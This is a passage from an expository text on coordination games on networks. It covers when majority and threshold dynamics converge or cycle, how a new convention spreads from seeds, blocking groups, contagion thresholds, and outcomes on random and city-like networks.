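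Gärtner and Zehmakan report exact limits on how long majority-following takes to settle in a network with n nodes and L links. The limit is L periods if indifferent nodes keep their present action, and L + n if indifferent nodes always choose the same action. With 1,000 nodes and ten neighbours each, those limits are 5,000 and 6,000 periods. Many networks settle far faster. *On the Voting Time of the Deterministic Majority Process* (2015) reports that when every node is linked to every other, majority-following settles within a constant number of periods, regardless of the number of nodes. It also notes that Frischknecht, Keller and Wattenhofer constructed dense networks in 2013 that need a number of periods proportional to the number of links.

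It can be hard to tell in advance which pattern a network will end in. Adam and colleagues proved that counting the possible final patterns and cycles is #P-complete, and nobody knows a fast general method for such problems. Simulating the process is one way to predict a chosen node's action after a given number of periods. Cristopher Moore proved that this prediction is P-complete when nodes follow the majority on grids of three or more dimensions. Researchers take that as strong evidence that even many computers working in parallel could not drastically shorten the simulation. *The Two-Dimensional Majority Rule is P-Complete* (2026) gives the corresponding result for two-dimensional grids.

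### Between the two extremes

Real people rarely revise all at once or strictly in turn. In a middle case, each node revises in a given period with probability p, independently of the others. If p is below 1, there is always some chance that only one node revises. The network can therefore reach an equilibrium from any pattern through a sequence of single switches, and given enough time it will reach one. Ramazi and colleagues' theorem covers this kind of partly simultaneous updating.

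If each node revises independently with probability p in each period, two linked nodes on different conventions agree as soon as exactly one of them revises, which has probability 2p(1 − p) per period. This takes two periods on average if p = 1/2, 5.6 if p = 0.9 and about 50 if p = 0.99. A small amount of irregularity is thus enough to end the cycle, though it may take many periods.

The random choice of who revises is essential to convergence here. *Distributed Computing with Adaptive Heuristics* (2009) shows that if a schedule may activate any group of nodes at any time, best responses can oscillate forever in any game with at least two equilibria. This includes every coordination game on a network, since everyone using A and everyone using B are both equilibria. Two linked nodes, for example, can oscillate forever if the schedule always activates both at once. Such schedules are plausible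 where an outside event sets the timing, such as an annual deadline for renewing contracts.

A weight on one's own present action can also stop the alternation. Goles, Montealegre and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical stability of threshold networks over undirected signed graphs*, derived an index that shows which networks are safe. Suppose that each node counts itself as one extra neighbour and keeps its action at a tie. For a network with n nodes and L links between different nodes, the index is then

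2L − 2n − 4r,

where r is the smallest number of links whose removal leaves no loop of odd length. If the index is negative for the network and for every smaller network formed by some of its nodes and the links among them, simultaneous updating always ends in a fixed pattern, whatever the thresholds.

A tree with n nodes has n − 1 links and no loops, so its index is −2 and it always settles. A ring with an odd number of nodes has an index of −4 and also settles. A ring with an even number of nodes has an index of 0 and can alternate. For example, if nodes follow the majority, the pattern A, B, A, B around a ring of four flips in every period, because each node's two neighbours outvote its own action.

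In the same ring, the outcome can depend on the schedule. Goles and colleagues ran the ring under three schedules, with a rule that makes a node switch at a tie. This example instead uses the stay rule, with q = 1/2 and no weight on a node's own action, and nodes 1 to 4 start with B, A, B, A. If all the nodes revise together, they alternate for ever. If they revise singly in the order 1, 2, 4, 3, node 1 switches to A, nodes 2 and 4 are then at a tie and keep A, and node 3 switches to A, so all four use A. If nodes 1 and 4 revise together, then nodes 2 and 3 together, nodes 1 and 4 exchange conventions. Every node is then at a tie, and the ring stays half on A and half on B.

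### Separate thresholds for adopting and dropping

Suppose a node adopts A when at least u of its neighbours use it, and drops A when fewer than w do. With a switching cost, w is at most u. The node switches only when its gain exceeds the cost, so every switch still raises the potential, and play still converges when nodes revise one at a time.

If w is larger than u, a node may adopt A and then drop it because too few others use it. Thomas Schelling observed this among pedestrians, who step into the road against the lights and turn back if too few others follow. Myopic best response in a coordination game does not produce this behaviour on its own, but it would if people enjoyed the change itself, which works like a negative switching cost.

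Kuhlman, Mortveit and colleagues (2011) showed in *Bifurcations in Boolean Networks* that if all nodes revise together, every run still ends in a fixed pattern or a cycle of two, for any u and w. If nodes revise one at a time in a fixed repeating order, play always settles into a fixed pattern when w is at most u, but can cycle for ever when w is larger. The paper's thresholds count a node's own action, but the results translate directly into numbers of neighbours.

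Their example is a ring with u = 1 and w = 2, so a node adopts A if one neighbour uses it but keeps A only if both do. The nodes revise in the order 1, 2, 3 and so on. Suppose that only node 5 on a ring of eight uses A. Node 4 revises first among its neighbours and adopts A. Node 5 then has only one neighbour using A, so it drops A. After one round A has moved to node 4, and after another it has moved to node 3. A keeps travelling around the ring, and the pattern repeats every seven rounds. In this case, taking turns produces a longer cycle than simultaneous updating can.

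### One-way influence

A small supplier may have to use its largest customer's file format, while the customer does not care what the supplier uses. The models so far exclude such one-way dependence because their links are symmetric. Morris calls this symmetry "a substantive assumption", since it implies that if one player cares about another's action, the other must care about the first player's.

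Suppose three nodes form a ring in which node 2 copies node 1, node 3 copies node 2, and node 1 copies node 3. Node 1 starts on A and the others on B. If all three revise together, A moves to node 2, then to node 3, then back to node 1, and the pattern repeats every three periods. The theorem of Goles and Olivos therefore fails here. Its proof does not apply because it counts a link between A-users in the energy for both of its ends, whereas each link in this ring affects only one.

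Play can also continue forever when nodes revise one at a time. If node 2 revises first, it adopts A. If node 1 revises next, it sees that node 3 uses B and switches back to B. Now only node 2 uses A, and the same two steps can move A to node 3. After six switches, each of them profitable, the process returns to its starting pattern, so no potential function can exist.

This continues only if the nodes revise in just the right order. If the next node to revise is instead chosen at random, then with one A-user the next switch is equally likely to lead to zero or two, and with two it is equally likely to lead to one or three. Starting from one A-user, all three nodes end up on A with probability 1/3 and on B with probability 2/3, after two switches on average.

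Influence can be one-way even when every link runs both ways, if the two ends give the link different weights. Suppose three people are all linked to one another, and each gives the person before them three times as much weight as the person after them. At q = 2/5, the person before has 3/4 of the total weight, which is enough to cause a switch, while the person after has only 1/4. Each person then behaves exactly like a node in the one-way ring. Different thresholds do not cause this problem, because the potential can account for them.

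In two-action games on one-way networks, some sequence of profitable switches always leads to an equilibrium. *Coordination Games on Directed Graphs* (2016) showed this for switches by single nodes or by groups acting together. *Coordination Games on Weighted Directed Graphs* (2019) found that 2n such switches are enough in a network of n nodes, even when links have weights. Other sequences may never end, as on the ring of three.

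In *Robust Coordination of Linear Threshold Dynamics on Directed Weighted Networks* (2021), Arditti, Como and colleagues asked when nodes that revise one at a time, at random moments, are certain to end up on the same convention. With two equally good conventions and the stay rule, this happens if the network cannot be divided into two groups such that every node gives at least half of its total weight to its own group. The one-way ring of three meets this condition because any division separates some node from the one it copies. They also let an outside influence shift the thresholds over time, and gave conditions under which the network still reaches agreement however the influence varies within known limits.

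### When the new convention can only grow

Studies of how a new convention spreads usually start with a few fixed seeds using A and all other nodes using B. A node that switches to A never switches back, because the number of its neighbors using A never falls.

The final set of A-users is also the same for every order of revision. Suppose two orders led to different final sets, S and T, and S contained a node missing from T. Let v be the first node outside T to adopt A in the order that produced S. Every earlier adopter is in T, so v has at least as many A-using neighbours in T as it had when it adopted. It would therefore adopt A in the other order too, and T could not have been final. Hence every node in S is in T, and by the same argument every node in T is in S. The proof does not use the symmetry of links, so the result also holds with one-way influence. It also holds when any number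 of nodes revise at the same time.

The order still affects how long adoption takes. Suppose ten nodes stand in a line, node 1 is a fixed seed, and a node adopts A if at least one neighbour uses it. If the others revise in the order 2, 3, …, 10, everybody uses A after one round. If they revise in the order 10, 9, …, 2, only one node adopts per round, so adoption takes nine rounds.

Free seeds can change the outcome. Suppose each node on an infinite line is linked to the two nearest nodes on each side, with a = 3 and b = 2, so a node needs at least two A-users among its four neighbours to adopt A. Nodes 1 and 2 start on A. If they are fixed seeds, nodes 0 and 3 each see two A-users and adopt, and A then spreads along the whole line.

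If nodes 1 and 2 are free seeds and all nodes revise together, nodes 0 and 3 adopt A while nodes 1 and 2, each with only one A-using neighbour, drop it. The two pairs switch back in the next period and keep alternating forever, and A never reaches any other node. If nodes revise one at a time, the outcome depends on which of these four goes first. If node 0 or node 3 goes first, three nodes in a row use A, each with two A-using neighbours, and A spreads everywhere. If node 1 or node 2 goes first, it drops A, which leaves the other seed with no A-using neighbour, and A disappears. If nodes revise at random, each outcome has probability 1/2.

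Morris shows that if a finite group can spread A to everyone when its members and later adopters never switch back, then some finite group can also do so when everybody is free to switch. On this line, one more seed is enough. If nodes 1, 2 and 3 start on A, they support one another and A spreads whatever the order in which nodes revise.

### Starting from a mixture

When some nodes want to adopt A and others want to drop it, where the network ends up can depend on the order in which they revise. Even small networks have far too many orders to try them all, but Neary (2026), in *On the equilibrium lattice of supermodular games*, found that two orders are enough to identify the extreme outcomes. His result covers games in which additional A-users never make A less attractive to anyone, and it does not require symmetric links.

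His method uses two one-directional processes. The upward process allows only switches from B to A, and the downward process allows only switches from A to B. Each runs until nobody wants to make an allowed switch. The order of switches within a process doesn't affect its result, for the same reason that it doesn't when adoption is growing. Running the downward process and then the upward one leads to the lowest equilibrium that one-at-a-time play can reach from the starting pattern. Everyone who uses A in this equilibrium also uses A in every other reachable one. Running the upward process first leads to the highest reachable equilibrium.

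Everyone still on A after the downward process wants to stay there, given the support of the others who remain. They will therefore never leave, whatever the order of play, so every reachable equilibrium has them on A, along with everyone who would join them in the upward process. These additional adopters don't make anyone want to leave A, so the upward process ends at an equilibrium, which is the lowest one reachable. The argument for the highest equilibrium is the same with A and B exchanged. Each process takes at most n switches, and finding both equilibria takes four processes, so the total is at most 4n switches.

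When the initial B-users are fixed seeds, they never leave, so the downward process changes nothing and both sequences reduce to the upward process. The lowest and highest equilibria are then the same, and the order does not matter.

Neary illustrates the general case with a network of six nodes and a threshold of 0.6:

| Node | Neighbours | A-users needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 6 | 1 |
| 2 | 3, 4, 6 | 2 |
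| 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 2, 5 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 6 | 1, 2 | 2 |

There are four equilibria. Either nobody uses A, or everybody does, or nodes 2, 3, 4 and 5 do, or nodes 1, 2, 3 and 6 do.

If nodes 2, 4, 5 and 6 start on A, nodes 1 and 3 want to adopt A and node 6 wants to drop it. In the downward process, node 6 drops A, which leaves node 2 with one A-using neighbour out of three, so node 2 drops it as well. Nodes 4 and 5 follow, and no node uses A any more. In the upward process, nodes 1 and 3 adopt A, and every node uses it. Running the opposite process afterwards changes neither result, so the reachable equilibria range from no nodes using A to all nodes using it, and all four equilibria lie within that range.

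One-at-a-time play can reach only three of them:

| Switches, in order | Final A-users | Potential after each switch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6, 2, 4 and 5 drop A | nobody | −1.6, −0.8, −0.6, 0 |
| 3 adopts A, 6 drops it | 2, 3, 4, 5 | −1.4, −1.2 |
| 1 and 3 adopt A | everybody | −1.4, −1.0 |

The equilibrium in which nodes 1, 2, 3 and 6 use A cannot be reached from the starting pattern. Node 4 would have to drop A, which it does only after node 2 has, since node 5 will not drop A before node 4 does. Node 2 drops A only if nodes 3 and 6 are both on B, because node 4 is still on A. Once node 2 is on B, neither node 3 nor node 6 will adopt A unless node 2 does, so node 2 never has the two A-using neighbours it needs to switch back. The potential alone does not exclude this equilibrium, because its potential of −1.2 is above the starting pattern's −1.8.

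If the next node to revise is always chosen at random, everybody ends up on A with probability 1/2, only nodes 2, 3, 4 and 5 do with probability 1/3, and nobody does with probability 1/6. If node 1 switches first, node 6 has the two A-using neighbours it needs, and everybody ends up on A whatever the later order. If node 6 switches first, node 1 loses its only A-using neighbour, and universal adoption is no longer possible.

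Neary proved that the range between the lowest and highest reachable equilibria can only shrink as nodes revise, even when several revise together. Simultaneous play may cycle, but it can't bring back an outcome that earlier revisions have ruled out. From the same starting pattern, if all six nodes revise in every period, nodes 2, 3, 4 and 5 use A from the first period on, while nodes 1 and 6 keep swapping conventions forever. The range has narrowed to two equilibria, which differ only in whether nodes 1 and 6 use A. If node 1 or node 6 misses a single turn, the network settles on one of these equilibria.

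Neary assumes that no node is ever indifferent, which holds in his example. The results also hold for thresholds that allow ties if indifferent nodes always choose A or always choose B, because each rule is equivalent to a slightly different threshold at which ties cannot occur.

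## How far the new convention spreads

With fixed seeds, the final set of A-users is the same whatever order the nodes revise in, so an algorithm can find it using the order that takes the least work. One procedure keeps a count of each node's neighbours on A and a queue of new adopters whose neighbours have not yet reacted.

1. Work out how many A-users each node needs, which is qd rounded up to a whole number.
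2. Set every count to zero and put the seeds in the queue.
3. Take the node at the front of the queue and add 1 to the count of each of its neighbours. If a neighbour on B now has the number it needs, switch it to A and put it at the back of the queue.
4. Repeat step 3 until the queue is empty.

Each node enters the queue at most once, so the procedure uses each link at most twice, once from each end. A network of 1,000 nodes with ten neighbours each has 5,000 links and needs at most 10,000 additions. Under keep-old the steps are the same, but a node with d neighbours switches only when more than qd of them use the new convention.

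In a six-node example from Easley and Kleinberg, two nodes are seeds and q = 2/5. The other four, r, s, t and u, have three neighbours each, so each needs two neighbours using A to switch. Nodes r and t are each linked to both seeds. Nodes s and u are linked to each other, and each is also linked to one seed and to a different one of r and t. After the seeds are processed, r and t have a count of 2 and switch, while s and u have a count of 1. Processing r and t raises the counts of s and u to 2, so they switch too and everyone uses A.

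In one 17-node network, nodes 7 and 8 are the seeds. With a threshold of q = 2/5, nodes 5 and 10 adopt A first, then 4 and 9, then 6. No other nodes switch, which leaves seven nodes on A and ten on B. With q = 1/3, A spreads from the same seeds to all 17 nodes.

For any set of seeds, there is a largest q at which A spreads to every node. Higgins and Sabarwal (2023), in *Control and spread of contagion in networks with global effects*, compute it by running best responses repeatedly while lowering q. When the spread stops, one can lower q just enough for another node to switch, which means lowering it to the largest share of A-using neighbours that any remaining B-user has. The spread then continues from where it stopped, because every node that adopts A at a higher q also adopts it at a lower one. In the 17-node network, no B-user has more than a third of its neighbours on A when the spread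 stops at q = 2/5, so q must fall to 1/3.

### What stops the spread

The ten nodes left on B in that network form two groups, nodes 1 to 3 and nodes 11 to 17. Each node has at least two thirds of its neighbours in its own group, so at most one third of them are on A, less than the 2/5 it needs to switch.

Under adopt-new, A fails to reach everyone if and only if the non-seed nodes contain a blocking group, which is a group where each member has more than a share 1 − q of its neighbours inside the group. Easley and Kleinberg give a short proof of this form of Morris's idea.

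No member of a blocking group ever adopts A, because the first to do so would have no reason to switch. Until then the whole group uses B, so all of this member's A-using neighbours are outside the group. More than a share 1 − q of its neighbours are inside, so fewer than the share q it needs to switch can be using A.

Now suppose A stops spreading before it reaches everyone. Each node still using B must have less than a share q of its neighbours using A, since otherwise it would switch. More than a share 1 − q of its neighbours therefore use B, so the nodes still using B form a blocking group.

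Under the keep-old rule, a node stays on B when exactly a share q of its neighbours are on A, so a group can block A if each member has at least a share 1 − q of its neighbours inside the group. When thresholds differ, each member i needs more than a share 1 − qᵢ of its neighbours inside the group, and the rest of the proof is unchanged.

The union of two blocking groups is also a blocking group, because adding nodes to a group never lowers the share of a member's neighbours that are inside it. There is therefore a largest blocking group, which is exactly the set of nodes left on B. The queue finds this group directly. Checking every group would be impractical, since the 15 non-seeds of the small example already form 32,767 groups and 100 non-seeds form more than 10³⁰.

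The result also helps in choosing extra seeds. In the 17-node network at q = 2/5, persuading node 12 or node 13 to adopt A leads the rest of nodes 11 to 17 to adopt it too. Persuading node 11 or node 14 leads no other node to switch, because the other six nodes in that group still block A.

Nodes 2, 11, 12, 13 and 14 each have one neighbour on A, so they know about the new convention, but they never adopt it because one neighbour is too few to make switching worthwhile. Easley and Kleinberg conclude more generally that links between otherwise separate communities spread news well but spread high-threshold conventions poorly, because the person at the far end usually has many neighbours who still do things the old way.

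### How many seeds it takes

The new convention spreads from the seeds to every node exactly when every blocking group contains at least one seed. Choi and McDevitt (2026), in *Minimum Contagious Sets in Trees with Degree-Proportional Thresholds*, use this fact to find the fewest seeds that can convert a tree. If a network contains five blocking groups with no members in common, it needs at least five seeds. In a tree, the minimum number of seeds equals the largest number of connected blocking groups with no members in common.

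The number of seeds needed to spread the new convention to a whole tree depends heavily on the tree's shape. If one node is linked to all the others and they are linked only to it, seeding that node is enough at any q. At q = 2/5, the number needed for a tree of 100 nodes ranges from 1 to 33, and every whole number in that range occurs for some tree.

A small change in q can also greatly change the number of seeds needed to convert everyone. Suppose an organisation has ten levels and everyone above the bottom level has two subordinates, which makes 1,023 people. At q = 1/3, a manager needs only one neighbour on A, so a single seed anywhere converts everyone. Just above 1/3, the organisation needs 256 seeds. Each of the 256 managers on the ninth level now needs two A-users among one superior and two subordinates. The subordinates have no other neighbours and will not switch before the manager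 does, so the manager and both subordinates stay off A unless one of the three is a seed.

At q = 1/3, one seed is still enough however many levels are added. When q is above 1/3, about a quarter of the whole organisation must start on A, whatever its size.

### The contagion threshold

Morris's contagion threshold is the largest q at which a finite set of seeds can convert an infinite network, so there is no need to decide how many seeds count as few. The table lists some of his values and the payoff that A must have for a given b.

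| Network | Neighbours per node | Contagion threshold | Smallest a at which A can spread |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Line | 2 | 1/2 | b |
| Square grid | 4 | 1/4 | 3b |
| Square grid with diagonals | 8 | 3/8 | 1.67b |
| Square grid, with links to all nodes up to two steps away in each dimension | 24 | 5/12 | 1.4b |
| Three-dimensional grid | 6 | 1/6 | 5b |
| Row of groups of m people who all know one another, each with one link to the group on either side | m + 1 | 1/(m + 1) | mb |
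| Hierarchy with m subordinates each | m + 1 (the head has m) | 1/(m + 1) | mb |

On the square grid, A spreads from a single fixed seed at q = 1/4, because a node then needs only one neighbour using A. Above 1/4, every node needs at least two. Any finite set of seeds lies entirely to the left of some vertical line. The nodes just right of that line have three of their four neighbours on the right side, and those farther right have all four, so the group is 3/4-cohesive and A never enters it. The exact threshold is therefore 1/4.

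When diagonal neighbours count, a node next to the line has three of its eight neighbours across it, so the same group blocks A at any q above 3/8. At q = 3/8, a node adopts A once three of its neighbours use it. If a three-by-three block starts on A, the node facing the middle of each side touches three A-users and adopts. The nodes on either side of it then touch three and adopt, followed by the corner nodes. The block is now five by five and keeps growing in the same way.

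Adding the diagonals raises the threshold from 1/4 to 3/8, although each node then has more neighbours. The threshold rises because the new neighbours are often neighbours of one another, so a node tends to have several adopters among its neighbours. In the row of closed groups, by contrast, each person has only one neighbour in the next group, and larger groups lower the threshold.

### Why the threshold never exceeds one half

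No network has a contagion threshold greater than 1/2. Easley and Kleinberg prove this by counting border links, which join an A-user to a B-user. A finite set of seeds starts with a finite number of these links. If q is above 1/2, a node switches to A only when more than half of its neighbours use A. When it switches, its links to A-users stop being border links and its links to B-users become border links, so the total number of border links falls.

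The argument still holds if several nodes switch at once. A link between two of them joins two B-users before the switch and two A-users after it, so it is never a border link. The number of border links therefore falls by at least one for every node that switches, and it can't go below zero. Ten seeds with eight neighbours each have at most 80 border links, so they can convert at most 80 other nodes in a network of any size.

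At q = 1/2 under adopt-new, a node may switch when exactly half of its neighbours use A, so the number of border links need not fall. On the line, it stays at two forever, one at each end of the run of A-users, and A keeps spreading.

In the basic game, the bound means that a worse convention that starts from a finite set of seeds can't displace a better one, but it doesn't guarantee that a better one will spread. On the grid with diagonals, if q is between 3/8 and 1/2, everyone gets a higher payoff if all use A than if all use B, but no finite set of seeds can spread A to the whole grid.

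### Which networks come close to one half

Morris found two properties that together bring the threshold close to 1/2. One is low neighbour growth, meaning that the number of people within k steps of a given person grows more slowly than any exponential as k increases. This number is 2k + 1 on the line and 2k² + 2k + 1 on the square grid. In a hierarchy where each person has two subordinates, it roughly doubles with every step.

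The other property is uniformity. A network is δ-uniform if its nodes can be numbered outwards from a core group, nearest first, so that the share of neighbours with lower numbers differs by at most δ between any two nodes far enough out. Morris proved that a network with both properties has a contagion threshold of at least 1/2 − δ.

If δ is zero and everyone far out has a third of their neighbours on the inner side and two thirds on the outer side, each layer of people has about twice as many links outwards as inwards. The number of links between layers then roughly doubles at every step. Because nobody has more than a fixed number of neighbours, the number of people must also grow exponentially. If growth is slower than exponential, the share of neighbours on the inner side must be at least a half, so A can spread one node after another at any q up to 1/2.

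The hierarchy is uniform, because everyone below the head has exactly one superior among m + 1 neighbours, but it grows exponentially. The square grid grows slowly but is not uniform. The nodes at a given distance from a centre form a diamond, and most of them have two neighbours closer to the centre. The four corner nodes have only one, so A stops spreading there if nodes need two neighbours using A to switch.

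Overlapping circles of friends slow the growth. Morris cites a study of junior high school students by Rapoport and Horvath, in which chains of friendship through each student's best and second-best friends reached new people much more slowly than chains through seventh- and eighth-best friends. A new convention may therefore spread more easily if it matters mainly between close friends than if it matters between acquaintances.

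In acquaintance networks as a whole, the number of people reachable from one person does not seem to grow slowly with the number of steps. Stanley Milgram's experiment in the 1960s put the median distance between two Americans at five steps, and he estimated that each had about 500 acquaintances. If 200 million people instead stood in a circle, each knowing the 250 nearest on either side, the median distance would be 200,000 steps.

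Contagion can still occur when the number of people within reach grows quickly, provided most links are local. In one of Morris's examples, everyone on a line knows all the people within r steps, and a hierarchy in which each person has m subordinates also links the same people over long distances. The contagion threshold is at least r/(2r + m + 1). With r = 50 and m = 5, this bound is 0.47, even though the hierarchy alone makes the number of people within reach grow about fivefold with every step. The few long links lower the threshold only slightly because each person still has nearly half of their neighbours on the side from which A is spreading.

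### Two conventions side by side

A pattern with both conventions is an equilibrium if the A-users form a q-cohesive group and the B-users form a (1 − q)-cohesive one. In Neary's six-node network, the equilibrium in which only nodes 2 to 5 use A meets this condition at q = 0.6, because each A-user has at least two thirds of its neighbours on A and each B-user has at least half of its neighbours on B.

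Morris proved that if a network has low neighbour growth and a contagion threshold ξ, both conventions can coexist in equilibrium for every q from ξ to 1 − ξ. On the square grid, this range is 1/4 to 3/4. A straight border between A-users and B-users is then stable, because everyone beside it has three of their four neighbours on their own side. If diagonal neighbours also count, the range shrinks to 3/8 to 5/8. On the line, the two conventions can coexist only if they are equally good.

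For q up to 1/2, the proof uses low growth to find a finite group whose members each have at least half of their neighbours inside it. This group can keep A. Because q is at least ξ, the rest of the network contains a group that can keep B. Everyone else can then settle on A or B without making either group switch. Several conventions can therefore last easily in a network where it is hard for a new one to spread, and equally good conventions can always coexist when growth is low.

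### Seeds scattered at random

Early users of a product are rarely all in one place. Suppose instead that every node of an infinite network starts on A with some small probability, independently of the others. If the network looks the same from infinitely many positions, as a grid does, then every finite pattern of seeds will appear somewhere. Random seeds therefore spread A at least as far as the best finite group does.

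On the square grid, random seeds seem to do much better than a finite group, which can spread A everywhere only up to q = 1/4. Morris takes a result that In Ho Lee and Ákos Valentinyi published in 2000 for large finite grids to suggest that random seeds succeed at any q below 1/2.

Scattered A-users help a large group of A-users grow. If q is between 1/4 and 1/2, a node adopts A only when at least two of its four neighbours use it. A solid square of A-users cannot grow on its own, because a node just outside it touches only one. But if one extra A-user sits against a side of the square, the nodes beside it touch two and adopt, then their neighbours do the same, until the whole side has moved out by one row.

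If 10% of nodes are fixed seeds, the chance that a 100-node side of a square has no seed next to it is less than 1 in 30,000. A large enough square will probably keep growing forever, and an infinite grid contains one somewhere. Growth is harder with free seeds, because a lone A-user drops A before the square reaches it. Small groups of A-users can keep A until then and help the square grow in the same way, but they are rarer, so the square must start larger.

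In a finite grid, a large enough square may never occur. Two neighbours using A are also enough to make a node switch under adopt-new at q = 1/2. Gärtner and Zehmakan found that the starting share A needs in this case falls very slowly as the grid grows. A result about an infinite grid can therefore be a poor guide to a city of a million people.

Random seeds do not help in every network. In the row of closed groups, two adjacent groups of m people form a blocking group at any q above 1/(m + 1). If each person starts on A with a small probability, some of these pairs start with no A-users and keep B forever. Small, tight groups spread throughout a network protect the old convention even when users of the new one are everywhere. Similarly, A can't take over the square grid at any q above 1/2, because two-by-two blocks of B-users keep B.

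### Random networks

If any two nodes are equally likely to be linked, and each has only a few neighbours, small loops are rare. So when one node adopts A, its neighbours usually have no other neighbour using A, and only those with at most 1/q neighbours will follow. In 2002, Duncan Watts studied when a single seed can start a spread that reaches a large part of a huge network of this kind.

Let pₖ be the share of nodes with k neighbours and z the average number. A link chosen at random leads to a node with k neighbours with probability kpₖ/z, because nodes with more links are easier to reach. That node has k − 1 further links through which to pass A on. On average, each new adopter leads to more than one further adopter if

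Σ k(k − 1)pₖ > z,

where the sum covers only the nodes with k ≤ 1/q.

At q = 1/4, this condition holds when the average number of neighbours is between about 1.1 and 3.9. Below that range, the network consists mostly of small separate pieces, and A can't spread from one to another. Above it, too many people have more than four neighbours, so a single neighbour using A isn't enough to persuade them. At q = 1/3 or 2/5, the condition fails for every average, so A almost never spreads far from a single seed.

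Higgins and Sabarwal simulated networks of 1,000 people in which newcomers mostly linked to people who already had many links. Here too, a given number of random seeds converted fewer people when each newcomer formed more links. When they also let the payoff from A rise with its use in the whole population, the outcome changed abruptly with the number of seeds. In most cases, the share of seeds that led to complete adoption was six or seven percentage points higher than the share that led to no spread.

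The outcome is very different when a random half of the population starts on A. *Best response dynamics on random graphs* covers this case for any coordination game with two actions. If a = 3 and b = 2, a person needs 2/5 of their neighbours on A, and about 1/2 of them start there, so almost everyone with many neighbours uses A after one round. When the average number of neighbours is above some multiple of log n, where n is the number of people and log is the natural logarithm, everyone uses A after one round with high probability.

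With fewer neighbours, some people hold out. The last obstacle to full adoption of A is a person who has one link to the rest of the network and two contacts who know nobody else. If all three start on B, at most a third of the middle person's neighbours ever use A, so the trio is a blocking group. Such trios disappear from the main connected part of the network once the average number of neighbours is well above (log n)/3 + log log n, which is about 7 for a million people. Above that level, everyone in this part adopts A with high probability. Below it, some people almost certainly stay on B.

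### Equally good conventions on random networks

In majority dynamics, the two conventions are equally good. If each node starts on either one with equal probability, chance typically gives one side a lead of about √N among N nodes. Goel and Sah (2026), in *Majority dynamics on sparse random graphs*, proved that when all nodes revise together under the stay rule, this lead is enough for all of them to end up on the same convention with high probability, provided that the average number of neighbours is at least N^ε for some fixed ε > 0.

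With an average of D neighbours, the lead grows by a factor of about √D in each period. In a population of a million with 100 neighbours each, a lead of about 1,000 would become 10,000 and then 100,000. The minority then shrinks by a factor of about D in each period, a phase that Kim and Tran (2022) call the landslide in *A new density limit for unanimity in majority dynamics on random graphs*. Goel and Sah's theorem gives full agreement within eight updates when the average number of neighbours is N^(1/3), which is 100 in this example. The theorem applies only to large enough N and does not establish whether a million is large enough.

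Earlier proofs followed the process for only the first few periods and so needed denser networks. Fountoulakis, Kang and Makai needed an average of about N^(1/2) neighbours, or 1,000 for a million people. *A New Bound in Majority Dynamics on Random Graphs* (Jaffe, 2024) lowered this to N^(1/3). The question remains open for averages that grow more slowly than every power of N. Agreement certainly fails if the average is well below log N, because some small groups then have no link to the rest. Kim and Tran call these groups "echo chambers". If such a group starts on one convention, the other never reaches it.

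In very dense networks, even a tiny majority can be decisive. Linh Tran and Van Vu showed that if each pair of people is linked with probability 1/2 and one side starts with six people more than half, that side wins over everybody with probability 0.99, whatever the size of the population. This result, which they called "the power of few", depends on everyone's neighbours being a nearly random sample of the population.

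People usually have more links within their own community than outside it. *Majority Dynamics on Assortative Sparse Stochastic Block Models* (Dumitriu, Juo and Wang, 2026) studies two such communities, with links redrawn at random in every period. An initial majority can still bring everyone to its convention. This can take three updates or a number that grows like a power of N, depending on the size of the majority and how much denser the links are inside communities. Because the links keep changing, no fixed group can block the majority for ever, as one could if the links were permanent.

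### When people's payoffs differ

Complete agreement is rare in practice, because some people will use a new program whatever their colleagues do and some never will. Pęski (2024), in *Random Utility Coordination Games on Networks*, assumes that each person draws a threshold independently from the same distribution and that no single neighbour has much influence. He then looks for what he calls a fuzzy convention x, in which almost everyone with a threshold below x uses A and almost everyone with a threshold above x uses B.

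Let P(x) be the share of people with a threshold of x or less. In a fuzzy convention, almost everyone sees about a share P(x) of neighbours on A. People with thresholds just below x are content with A and those just above it with B only if this share is x itself, so x = P(x). Several values of x can satisfy this equation. Pęski selects the one that maximises

∫₀ˣ (y − P⁻¹(y)) dy,

where P⁻¹(y) is the threshold of the person at position y when people stand in order from the easiest to persuade to the hardest. If everyone has the same threshold q, the integral up to 1 is 1/2 − q, so the rule selects A when q is below 1/2. It therefore extends risk dominance to people with different payoffs.

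In his example, 30% of people always use A, 30% always use B, and the remaining 40% all have the same threshold. Whether that threshold is 0.4 or 0.55, 30% and 70% on A are both stable. Going from 30% to 70% adds the integral of y minus the threshold over that range. With a threshold of 0.4, this is (0.5 − 0.4) × 0.4 = 0.04, so the rule selects 70% on A. With a threshold of 0.55, it is (0.5 − 0.55) × 0.4 = −0.02, so the rule selects 30%.

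Pęski proved that every large enough network of this kind has an equilibrium close to the selected value, for almost every draw of thresholds. On some networks, every equilibrium is close to that value. One such network is a city-like grid in which each person interacts with everyone in a large surrounding square.

He compared such a city with a random network in simulations with about 60,000 people and about 120 neighbours each. On the random network, the lowest equilibrium had about 30% on A and the highest about 70%, whether the threshold was 0.4 or 0.55. In the city, nearly all equilibria had about 70% on A when the threshold was 0.4. When it was 0.55, the lowest equilibrium and most of the highest ones had about 30% on A.

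The difference arises from where the undecided people with unusually many A-using neighbours live. Suppose the threshold is 0.4 and only the 30% who always use A do so at first. An undecided person needs 48 A-users among 120 neighbours but has 36 on average, so only about 1% have enough. On a random network these few are scattered, and their adoption barely changes the share of A-users among anyone else's neighbours. In the city, people who live close together share most of their neighbours, so many undecided people switch at once in a district with many committed A-users. Their adoption pushes people in the next district past the threshold, and A spreads through the city until nearly all the undecided have adopted it.

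## When nodes sometimes choose the worse action

People sometimes open the old program out of habit, or try the new one on a whim, even when their neighbours' choices make that the worse option. Under strict best response, a network where everyone uses B stays on B unless some nodes are seeded with A. If nodes occasionally err, A can get started without seeds, and nodes usually, but not always, follow the threshold rule.

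### From a step to an S-curve

Under the logit rule described earlier, a node chooses A with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βΔ)), where Δ is its payoff from A minus its payoff from B. If a share p of its d neighbours use A, then

Δ = pda − (1 − p)db = d(a + b)(p − q),

because b = q(a + b). The probability of choosing A is therefore

1/(1 + exp(−βd(a + b)(p − q))).

As p rises, this probability follows an S-shaped curve. At the threshold, p = q, the node is equally likely to choose either convention, and the slope is βd(a + b)/4. The curve is steeper when the node has more neighbours or the stakes are higher, and it approaches the best-response step as β grows. Each additional neighbour on A multiplies the odds of choosing A by e^(β(a + b)).

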